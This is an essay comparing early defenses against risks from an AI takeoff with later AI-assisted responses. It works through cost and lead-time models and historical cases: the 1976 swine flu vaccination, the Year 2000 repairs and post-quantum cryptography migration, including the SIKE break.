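# Building Defenses Before an AI Takeoff or Responding While It Happens

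## The choice between early defense and later response

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and other technology, so that years of change happen in months. A takeoff may not happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Their review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had more than 100 expert contributors. In a takeoff, new weapons and new ways of breaking into computers could arrive along with new medicines, and faster than governments and companies usually react.

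Societies can prepare for an AI takeoff in two ways. Early defense means building protection against a threat before it appears. Later response means building protection once the threat is visible, largely with AI labor.

Many older programs are written in C, a programming language that makes it easy to mishandle the computer's memory, and attackers use such mistakes to take over machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR to translate C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. This is an early defense because it removes flaws before anybody has exploited them. The later response would be to leave the old code alone until attacks increase, then use AI agents to find and patch the flaws. Stockpiling antibiotics, vaccines and medical equipment is an early defense against an engineered disease. The later response is to wait for the disease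 to appear, then use AI to speed up the search for a drug or vaccine that works against it.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For defenses, the risk of acting early is mostly that money and attention go to the wrong threat, while the risk of acting late is that a patch or vaccine arrives after the damage.

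Both kinds of defense matter more if governments can't keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping them out gets harder every year because the price of a given capability keeps falling. By the estimates they cite, training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more effort on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability without trying to limit who has it.

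Adaptation contributes to resilience, a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm. Early defense includes more than prevention, because recovery can also depend on preparation. A company can restore its systems from offline backups after a cyberattack only if it made the backups beforehand. As one remedy for data theft, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping false documents among the real ones, so that the thief cannot trust what he has taken. The false documents also have to be in place before the break-in.

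### Putting defensive technology first

The theory behind early defense is older than the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that someone will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. With a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of a ban could be terminal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular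 machines, it meant deploying defenses before many independent powers had the means of attack.

The same few paragraphs contain an early argument for later response. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to come before advanced nanotechnology, partly because it would speed up research and so shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defenses against them. He granted that superintelligence has dangers of its own, which this argument does not address.

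Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology ahead of risky ones, and Anders Sandberg gives examples of each in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies, such as electronic locks on nuclear weapons, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, leave it unchanged but reduce its harm. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, do the same job with less risk. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but has much the same content. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, Vitalik Buterin's program of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, puts more weight on speeding up defense than on slowing offense.

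The approach requires funders to foresee whether a technology will reduce or increase risk, and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible, and Sandberg's history of failed foresight shows why they don't claim more. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

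Sandberg also makes an argument for early work that does not depend on speed. A safety measure often does little if it arrives after people have settled into their habits. The locks on nuclear weapons, for example, date from the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and took many years to use them properly, and some units may have set every code to zeros. However, the working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) says the approach can still be useful when a harmful technology has spread widely.

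Defensive research can also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws is as useful to a criminal who wants to break in as to a company that wants to patch them. Bengio and colleagues report a similar case from chemistry, in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. They also cite a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Broad restrictions on such tools slow defenders down, while attackers can run open-weight models offline.

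Some defenses help attackers more than others. Stockpiled masks and programs already rewritten in a safer language barely help them. A tool that finds software flaws helps them a great deal, unless defenders get it first and finish patching before attackers have it. Bostrom classed advances that help offense and defense equally as neutral, except those made by responsible countries. But even if a tool eventually helps both sides equally, there may be a dangerous period when attackers can already use it and defenders are still testing their fixes.

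### When a given piece of work is worth most

Once we know which technologies to favor, we still have to decide when to start work on them. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examined this question for work against risks that threaten humanity's whole future. He found one reason to wait and four to start now.

Ord calls the argument for waiting "nearsightedness". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how best to address it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe. It might turn out that AI was not the main danger, that self-improvement was not the dangerous part of AI, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Her decision would not have been foolish, but it would have left her vulnerable to bad luck.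 Physical defenses carry the same risk, since a vaccine stockpile could turn out to be for the wrong disease.

By contrast, course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, is better done early because corrections help more the sooner they are made. Self-improvement also belongs early, for the same reason that people take degrees at the start of a career rather than the end. Growth means using labor now to have more later. Ord thinks that ordinary investments might buy twice as much labor in two or three decades, and that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until everyone who is easy to recruit has joined.

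Ord's last consideration was serial depth. Some work has to be done in stages, and extra workers do not speed it up much. Builders, for example, need to finish one story of a skyscraper before they can start the next. Ord was less sure of this factor than of the others. The business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, which seemed short compared with the decades he was planning for.

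Ord concluded that people should first build flexible resources such as money, skills and political influence, and work directly on particular risks later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction would have ten times as much. These are one philosopher's estimates and are not based on data. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible. A reader replying to the forum copy of his essay went further, arguing that concrete work teaches things that planning can't, so people should try something small and revise their plans as they go.

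I think less of this carries over to defenses against an AI takeoff than it might seem, because two of Ord's premises do not hold there.

He was writing about research, where the steps that must happen in sequence may take only a year or two, while a vaccine plant needs a site, permits, machinery and inspections, in roughly that order. He was also looking 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey in which the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 among all 174 experts and 2050 among the leading AI researchers in that group. Nearsightedness is a strong reason to wait when the date is that far away, but it becomes a weaker one as the date gets closer.

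### Planning without a date

Ord has since changed his own estimate. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median of 2038, 12 years away, for transformative AI, roughly defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of science and technology. This threshold differs somewhat from the one in the old survey. The median is the part of his forecast he would least like people to remember, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

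One argument for a wide range of possible arrival dates for powerful AI is that well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually unsure. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI that matches top human experts.

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses are left. Putting off early defense until the date is clear therefore amounts to choosing later response, even if unintentionally.

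A wide spread of possible arrival dates also makes slow projects more worthwhile than people tend to assume. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner than that, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Ord's distribution, a 30-month defense project begun in March 2026, when he published the essay, would have had at least a 90% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrived.

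Early defenses may also be out of date if the takeoff comes late. By 2040, supplies bought in 2026 may have expired, and the systems that 2026 software was written to protect may no longer be in use. Ord advises less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the details of today's world. This favors early defenses that work against many threats, such as masks and clean air, which help whatever the disease turns out to be.

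### How long a defense takes

Lead time is the time from deciding on a defense to having it in use. AI can shorten some of it and not the rest, and a simple formula separates the two:

lead time = research time ÷ AI speed-up + time that AI cannot shorten

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, AI makes research ten times as fast, and 12 months pass between the first clear sign of a threat and the first serious attack. A software tool needs 24 months of research at ordinary speed and 1 month of rollout. A factory for protective equipment needs 6 months of design and 24 months of construction.

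| Defense | Lead time without AI | With a tenfold speed-up | With an unlimited speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tool | 25 months | 3.4 months | 1 month |
| Factory | 30 months | 24.6 months | 24 months |

The tool needs far more research than the factory, but it can wait. It would fit into the 12 months with a speed-up of only 2.2, so the case for waiting holds even if AI falls well short of a tenfold speed-up. The full tenfold speed-up would leave more than eight months to notice the threat and debate how to respond. The factory would miss the window no matter how capable the AI is. At ordinary speed, its builders would have to start 18 months before the window opens. Drawing up the plans in advance without starting construction would save only about two and a half weeks.

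The 12 months are invented but not absurd. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. One rough guide to its length is how far the best open-weight models lag behind frontier models, the most capable of their time. Bengio and colleagues put that gap at about a year or slightly less. The speed-up is also available only while the AI is good enough to do the research and still under human control, a period that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "crunch time."

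The formula probably overstates how well later response would work. Some research time can't be shortened by AI. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often fail to work as intended, so somebody has to spend weeks testing them in a laboratory. One month may also be too short for rolling out the software tool. Hospitals and power companies are slow to adopt AI security tools because they have no standard way to check their quality, while attackers don't wait for such checks. But AI might also find ways to build factories faster, which would shorten the 24 months.

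### What early defense is worth

It may be worth building a defense early even if it could wait. A defense that has to be built early may still cost too much to be worth building. To compare early defense with later response, let *c* be the cost of early defense and *q* the probability that the threat comes. If it comes, a later response costs *c′*, and a failed defense results in damage *D*. Early defense works with probability *e* and later response with probability *r*.

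Whoever builds early pays *c* in any case and suffers the damage if the threat comes and the defense fails, an expected cost of *c* + *q* × (1 − *e*) × *D*. Whoever waits pays nothing unless the threat comes, for an expected cost of *q* × (*c′* + (1 − *r*) × *D*). Early defense is the better choice when

*c* < *q* × (*c′* + (*e* − *r*) × *D*)

As an illustration, let early defense cost 1 unit and later response 0.3, with damage of 100, a 10% chance of the threat, and an early defense that works 80% of the time. Early defense then has an expected cost of 3. Waiting costs about 5 if the later response works half the time, and about 2 if it works as often as the early defense. The two courses break even at an *r* of about 0.70. Changing one number at a time moves that point:

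| Change | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Later response is free (*c′* = 0) | 0.70 |
| Early defense costs three times as much (*c* = 3) | 0.50 |
| Damage is a quarter as large (*D* = 25) | 0.41 |
| The threat is a fifth as likely (*q* = 0.02) | 0.30 |

The second row is the surprising one. When the damage is large, the price of the response hardly matters, although people often defend later response on the ground that AI labor will be cheap. It matters much more whether the response works in time, which depends on lead time. For the factory in the earlier example, *r* is close to zero and early defense is the better choice in every row of the table, but *r* could be high for the software tool, and waiting might well be right.

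Nobody has good figures to put into the formula. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, so *e* is a guess, and *r* is a guess about machines that may not exist yet. The likelihood of the threat is no better known. The model is more useful for identifying which guess a disagreement depends on than for settling the disagreement.

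The inequality also counts costs and benefits for society as a whole. The builder of a defense bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so a company can have good reason to do nothing even when the inequality clearly favors acting. Funding has been small so far. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, and the UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

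Some early defenses are useful even if the threat never comes. Clean indoor air, for example, also prevents ordinary infections, and this benefit lowers the real value of *c*. By contrast, research that helps attackers raises *q* or *D*. The model also ignores that waiting can be useful, because a year's delay may show that the threat was imaginary. Waiting has this benefit only if enough time would remain to build the defense.

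The simple model's largest omission is the option of doing both, where a society builds defenses early and responds later only if the threat comes and those defenses fail. With the same numbers and an *r* of 0.75, early defense alone has an expected cost of 3 and later response alone about 2.5, so waiting is the better choice in the simple model. Doing both has an expected cost of about 1.5. Early defense is then worth adding as long as the later response works less than about 88% of the time, compared with 70% in the either-or comparison. This assumes that the two fail independently and that there is still time to respond after the first failure. If an unusual pathogen defeats both the stockpiled drug and the one that AI designs in a hurry, the later response adds little.

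Defenders can also build only part of a defense early. In the factory example, if advance work on the site, the permits and the slowest machinery cut construction from 24 months to about 11, the plant would be ready within the 12 months and its design could wait for the AI.

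## Three earlier programs: swine flu, the Year 2000 bug and quantum computers

Governments have built defenses before against threats that had not arrived. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a flu pandemic, without knowing whether the threat was real, and the pandemic never came. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might fail on January 1, 2000. They knew the date but not how severe the failures would be. They are now replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break, and the main uncertainty is when that will happen.

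### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The state sent virus samples to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most were that winter's ordinary strain, but a few were swine flu, a strain that resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. David Sencer was director of the CDC and recommended the vaccination program, so the account is partly a defense of it.

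Two Americans had caught swine flu in the previous two years, both from pigs, and neither had spread it beyond their families. The Fort Dix recruits had not been near pigs. Blood tests showed that the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 of them. But health workers searched the surrounding communities and found no further cases. Some 19,000 people were at Fort Dix that January, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006), so the virus had reached little more than 1% of the base. Richard Krause, then head of the federal institute for infectious diseases, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the disease was also mild, apart from one or two deaths.

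On March 10 the government's advisory committee on vaccination concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new strain. In earlier pandemics, manufacturers had learned of the virus too late to make much vaccine, but this time they had months before the next flu season. They also had a reason to hurry. They grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and usually slaughtered the roosters after finishing a season's supply. They had just finished the supply for the coming season, and once they slaughtered the roosters, they could not have restarted production for several months.

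Sencer recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population and pay the states to administer it. The CDC argued in a memo that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford consulted a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, and announced the program with both men at his side. The budget was $137 million, although many newspapers reported $1.9 billion because Congress had put the money in a larger spending bill.

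At that price the program was a reasonable bet. The CDC compared the danger to the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and the 1968 pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans. Even a 1-in-50 chance of a repeat means an expected toll of 2,000 deaths. If the vaccine prevented a quarter of them, the program would have cost about $274,000 per death prevented, which is cheap by the standards of US regulators today, even after adjusting for inflation. The 1-in-50 chance and the one-quarter reduction are illustrative, but the program would still have been a reasonable bet with fairly large changes to either.

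### Making a vaccine and giving it

Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, thought it might be better to make the vaccine and hold it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He wanted doctors to be conservative about injecting foreign material, especially into 200 million people. But he spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered the suggestion when Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* for the next health secretary, Joseph Califano.

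Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that making a vaccine and giving it are separate decisions, and that officials had committed to both when they needed to decide only on production. The roosters were a good reason to start production in March, but not to promise then that everyone would get a shot in the fall. With the vaccine in storage, the government could have begun injections if swine flu appeared somewhere else. If it did not appear, the government would have lost little more than the cost of production.

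Ford's public promise made that option harder to use. Sencer and Millar accept that a presidential initiative is difficult to change or stop, and that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. In 1977, Congress's auditors recommended that officials who start such a program on thin evidence decide in advance when to reconsider it. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss this in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. At a review in October, before the injections started, officials could have asked whether anyone had detected the virus since February.

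The case against stockpiling was that flu might spread faster than people could be vaccinated if the campaign began only after it had spread. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory produced the virus strain for the vaccine, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The quiet months after February proved little, since in 1918 a spring outbreak at an army camp came months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer. The program's pace also supports Kilbourne. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate vaccinating the country's roughly 218 million people would have taken about 48 weeks, far longer than a flu season.

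However, a real pandemic would have brought many more people to the clinics. The government could have shipped the vaccine to the states, trained the staff and vaccinated only the people at highest risk. These steps would have shortened the delay between a second outbreak and mass vaccination without injecting healthy people against a virus that nobody could find. Alexander's idea of a stockpile was sound if officials did this work in advance, but a stockpile in a distant warehouse with no plan for using it would have been much less useful.

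### What went wrong with the campaign

Several problems arose that had little to do with the virus. In trials, children did not respond to a single dose, so researchers had to run a second set of trials with a new schedule. Then the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took over their liability for side effects. The CDC had anticipated this problem in January, before the outbreak, and proposed a law to compensate people harmed by vaccines. A member of the Surgeon General's staff had sent the proposal back with a note that this was not a problem. The government now gave in, and much of the public took the manufacturers' demand as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous.

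After vaccinations began, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people, but most investigators concluded that there were more cases than usual. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 450 cases among 45 million people. Later studies disagree about whether the vaccine was linked to the syndrome.

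Only mass use could have revealed so rare a side effect. Kilbourne mentions a clinical trial with 3,000 people, in which the expected number of extra cases would have been 0.03. The side effect would hardly have mattered in a pandemic, because the flu would have harmed far more people. But by December nobody had found swine flu spreading anywhere, so vaccination brought a small risk and no visible benefit. Officials suspended the campaign on December 16, and it never resumed for swine flu. Califano dismissed Sencer in February.

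Officials had the right defense for the threat they feared, since manufacturers had made flu vaccines for years. They also had a fair idea of when they would need it, because any pandemic would probably come by winter. Their mistake was to treat a possible pandemic as a near certainty. Neustadt and Fineberg list a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities among the results. That loss also makes the next early defense harder, because people who remember a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

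### The Year 2000 repair

Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so 99 meant 1999. On January 1, 2000, such a program could read 00 as 1900 and get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. Engineers knew the date of the threat and the remedy, which was to find the faulty code, rewrite it and test it. Owners had to replace some devices because the flaw was in the hardware. Nobody knew how many systems would fail or how much the failures would matter.

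The Conversation puts the total cost of preparing for the Year 2000 bug at around $300 billion, and other estimates run as high as $500 billion. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts the cost in the UK alone at about £20 billion over three years.

Some systems did fail. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports that the United States lost the use of a spy satellite for a few days. Some cash and ticket machines malfunctioned, and a New York video store charged a customer a late fee of about $91,000. According to *Rankin On Thursday*, The Gambia had major problems on the night. Computer Weekly argued that several of the failures would have been big news in any other week and seemed trivial only because people had expected an apocalypse.

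The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and had some side benefits. But he thinks most organizations should have chosen a later response called "fix on failure", which means leaving a system alone and repairing it if it breaks.

Quiggin's best evidence in *Y2K* comes from before the deadline. Many programs work with future dates, for example to plan a budget or renew a contract, so they would have to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. The consulting firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would happen before 2000. Quiggin points out that 1999 passed without serious incidents, even in the schools, businesses and countries that had done little to prepare. Organizations could have used that as a test and cut back their repairs. Instead, governments advised their citizens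 not to travel to countries such as Italy and Russia and withdrew non-essential embassy staff. Those countries also had few problems when 2000 arrived.

Defenders of the repairs have two main replies. The first is that software makers sent patches to customers worldwide, so even organizations that did nothing benefited. This is convincing for standard products such as operating systems, but less so for software that a bank or a ministry had written for itself, because nobody else could patch it. The second is that the countries that spent little also depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* makes this case for developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe, and adds that people there were more used to coping when things went wrong. But that does not explain Italy or South Korea, which had modern economies and reportedly did little to prepare.

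Quiggin's argument seems right for the schools and small businesses that could have worked on paper for a few days, but it is weaker for banks, power grids and hospitals. Fixing on failure works when failures come a few at a time, but these would have come on the same day, with every organization calling the same programmers. For a power company, a week without working computers could have cost far more than the repairs. Quiggin claims only that fix on failure was the best response "in most cases", which can be true even if it was the wrong response for the most important systems.

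Many organizations probably could have started later. Young reports in *Reflection on Y2K*, from the project managers' perspective, that those that did usually still met the deadline. The work therefore needed less lead time than many people feared, so it was possible to wait for some of the evidence from 1999. Late starters may have had it easier, though, because other companies had already paid for tools and learned how to use them.

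### Judging a defense when nothing happened

A successful defense can look like waste because people see the bill but not the damage it prevented. In a country that repaired its systems, January 1, 2000 would be quiet if the repairs worked, but also if the Year 2000 bug had been harmless all along. People therefore could not tell much from a quiet day there about whether the repairs were necessary.

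Suppose, for illustration, that an observer in 1999 gives a 50% chance that the bug is serious. If it is, the observer expects a 10% chance of visible trouble in a country that has made thorough repairs and 80% in an unprepared one, or 40% if the unprepared country receives other people's patches. If the bug is harmless, it causes no trouble anywhere. The observer then sees a quiet New Year in a single country.

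| Country observed | Chance of a quiet day if the bug is serious | Belief afterwards that the bug was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired its systems | 90% | 47% |
| Did nothing | 20% | 17% |
| Did nothing but received patches | 60% | 38% |

The outcome in the prepared country changes the observer's estimate by only three percentage points, while the outcome in the unprepared one changes it much more. This is why the dispute is mostly about Italy and Russia rather than the United States. The last row shows why the patches matter to defenders of the repairs. If the patches protected the countries that did nothing, those countries are a poor guide to what would have happened without any repairs.

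The swine flu program is easier to judge in this respect. No one had detected the virus for months before the first injections, so the vaccine cannot be the reason no pandemic came. But a decision to prepare can be good even if the threat never arrives. Whether the vaccination was a mistake depends on what officials could have known in March, when they started production, and in October, when they started injecting people.

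Better records would have helped us judge whether the Year 2000 repairs were worthwhile. Repair teams must have found a great many faults in testing, and a count of those that would have stopped a payment system or a power plant would be better evidence than the fact that the day passed quietly. Quiggin complains that nobody seriously evaluated the work afterwards. Business News' *Y2K funds seem to be well spent* doubted that we would ever know whether the money was justified, though its writer would not have wanted to spend nothing and then find a problem.

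An official who has to choose whether to prepare is in the same position. If nothing happens, people may accuse her of wasting money if she prepared, but hardly anyone notices if she did not. Sencer lost his job after the pandemic did not come, while his account does not name the staff member who had dismissed the liability problem in a handwritten note.

### Encryption and quantum computers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, and the bank proves its identity with a digital signature. Both steps rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one powerful enough (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*,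 2026). The planned defense is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers.

Attackers can copy encrypted traffic now, store it and decrypt it when a quantum computer is available. President Trump gave this as a reason for acting in his executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting such traffic, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A new encryption method protects only the messages that people send after they adopt it, so it cannot protect copies that attackers already have.

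Replacing encryption is also slow. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts it with ordinary security problems, where a company can patch a bug or remove malware once someone finds it. Encryption is part of software libraries, security hardware, certificates and communication protocols, and a company often cannot upgrade until its suppliers have. Earlier changes of cryptographic method took 10 to 20 years, according to findings from the US standards agency NIST summarized in Pogorelec's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

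The cryptographer Michele Mosca combined these facts in a simple test. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems guarding long-term secrets have to change earlier than others. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Mosca's inequality says that there is a problem if

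*x* + *y* > *z*

To see why, suppose someone sends a message with the old encryption just before the migration ends, *y* years from now, and it has to stay secret for another *x* years. If the quantum computer arrives before those *x* years are up, anyone who stored the message can read it while it is still sensitive. When *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the difference, *x* + *y* − *z*, is the number of years' worth of traffic that is exposed. This assumes that all systems change over at the end of the migration, so a gradual migration would expose less.

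| Secrecy needed (*x*) | Migration time (*y*) | Quantum computer arrives (*z*) | Traffic exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | None |
| 10 years | 10 years | 15 years | 5 years' worth |
| 25 years | 10 years | 20 years | 15 years' worth |
| 25 years | 3 years | 20 years | 8 years' worth |
| 25 years | 0 years | 20 years | 5 years' worth |

An organization in the top row could wait five years before starting. One with 25-year secrets is already late, because an attacker who kept its traffic from the past five years will be able to read it while it still needs to be secret. Migrating faster helps a good deal, which is why NIST advises agencies to start with their most sensitive and longest-lived data. But as the bottom row shows, even if AI could rewrite every system overnight, five years' worth of secrets would still be exposed. Postponing the work in the hope of such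 an AI would expose more secrets every year.

Nobody knows *z*. Some experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Quantum Computing* (2026). Microsoft and other companies warn that one could come within five, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* reports that in April 2015 Mosca put the chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental public-key method at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. This has not happened so far, so his odds, taken at face value, now imply a chance of about 42% by 2031.

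If a secret has to stay safe for 25 years and migration takes ten, the inequality implies that migration should start immediately unless the machine is at least 35 years away. Almost any of these forecasts would therefore lead an official to the same decision. The forecasts matter more for data that loses its value within a year, where waiting can be reasonable.

### The deadlines in late 2026

The US government originally aimed to finish the federal migration by 2035. Trump's order of June 2026 moved the deadline up for the most important civilian systems, which must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to replace key agreement first, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once he has a quantum computer, but he can't forge signatures until then. Signatures still need to be replaced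 before such a computer is running, because an attacker could use it to pose as a software maker and send out malicious updates.

In October NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The agency will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, which gives lower-risk systems and older equipment five more years. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029. By October a consultant's list of such dates included 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions, and regulators keep choosing earlier dates, according to *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026).

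The agencies are not ready for these dates. GAO examined whether 24 large federal agencies had listed the cryptography they use, estimated the funding they need and planned tests. None had fully done all three. Many lacked staff who understood cryptography or lacked a process for making the list. If a migration takes at least ten years, as earlier ones did, an agency that begins in late 2026 will finish in late 2036 at the earliest. The 2030 deadline is realistic only for a small set of systems that agencies prioritize.

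Delay also creates new work. The NSA warned in December 2026 that some equipment organizations buy today may be impossible to secure later. Buying equipment that can accept new encryption is therefore a useful early defense, even for organizations not ready to migrate.

### SIKE and the risk of choosing the wrong defense

The threat from quantum computers has been clear since 1994, but it has been unclear which defense is right. NIST began a public competition for post-quantum methods in 2016. One candidate, SIKE, let two computers agree on a secret key. It relied on a problem about maps between elliptic curves, and its short keys made it attractive. Cryptographers had studied the underlying method for about a decade without finding a serious weakness, and in July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition as a possible additional standard.

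Before the month was over, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack that recovered the secret key. They used a theorem from 1997 and extra values that SIKE's users had to publish along with their keys. On a single core of an ordinary processor, the attack took about an hour for the smallest version that NIST was considering and less than a day for the largest. An organization that had replaced its old encryption with SIKE to guard against future quantum computers would have exposed its data to anyone with an ordinary computer.

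SIKE was an early defense that failed, but the failure did little damage because NIST had not yet made it a standard and had other candidates that relied on different mathematics. In August 2024 NIST released three standards, none of which uses SIKE's method. The years of public attempts to break the candidates were part of the defense. A government that had picked a single method in 2017 and ordered everyone to use it could have done serious harm. But those years of testing also left more traffic for attackers to collect.

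Organizations can reduce this conflict by using a conventional and a post-quantum method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST's guidance allows such hybrids, although they need more computing power and can introduce complications and new security risks. Google and Cloudflare used a hybrid in 2019 when they tested SIKE on real web connections. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now break the SIKE part but will still need a quantum computer to break the conventional part, so the users are as well protected as if SIKE had never been used.

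## Which problems can be left to later AI: Forethought's test

People preparing for an AI takeoff, unlike the programmers who repaired the Year 2000 bug, have some reason to expect a far better workforce to arrive before their deadline, so they have to decide which work to leave to it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) take up that question in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call the takeoff an "intelligence explosion" and expect it to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

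Forethought is responding to a view it considers common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, will take over, and no other preparation will matter. An aligned one will solve the remaining problems better than we could, so alignment is the only thing worth working on now. For defense, this would mean putting off vaccines, safer software and new treaties until a superintelligence can handle them.

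### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for many problems. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, someone who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed hers.

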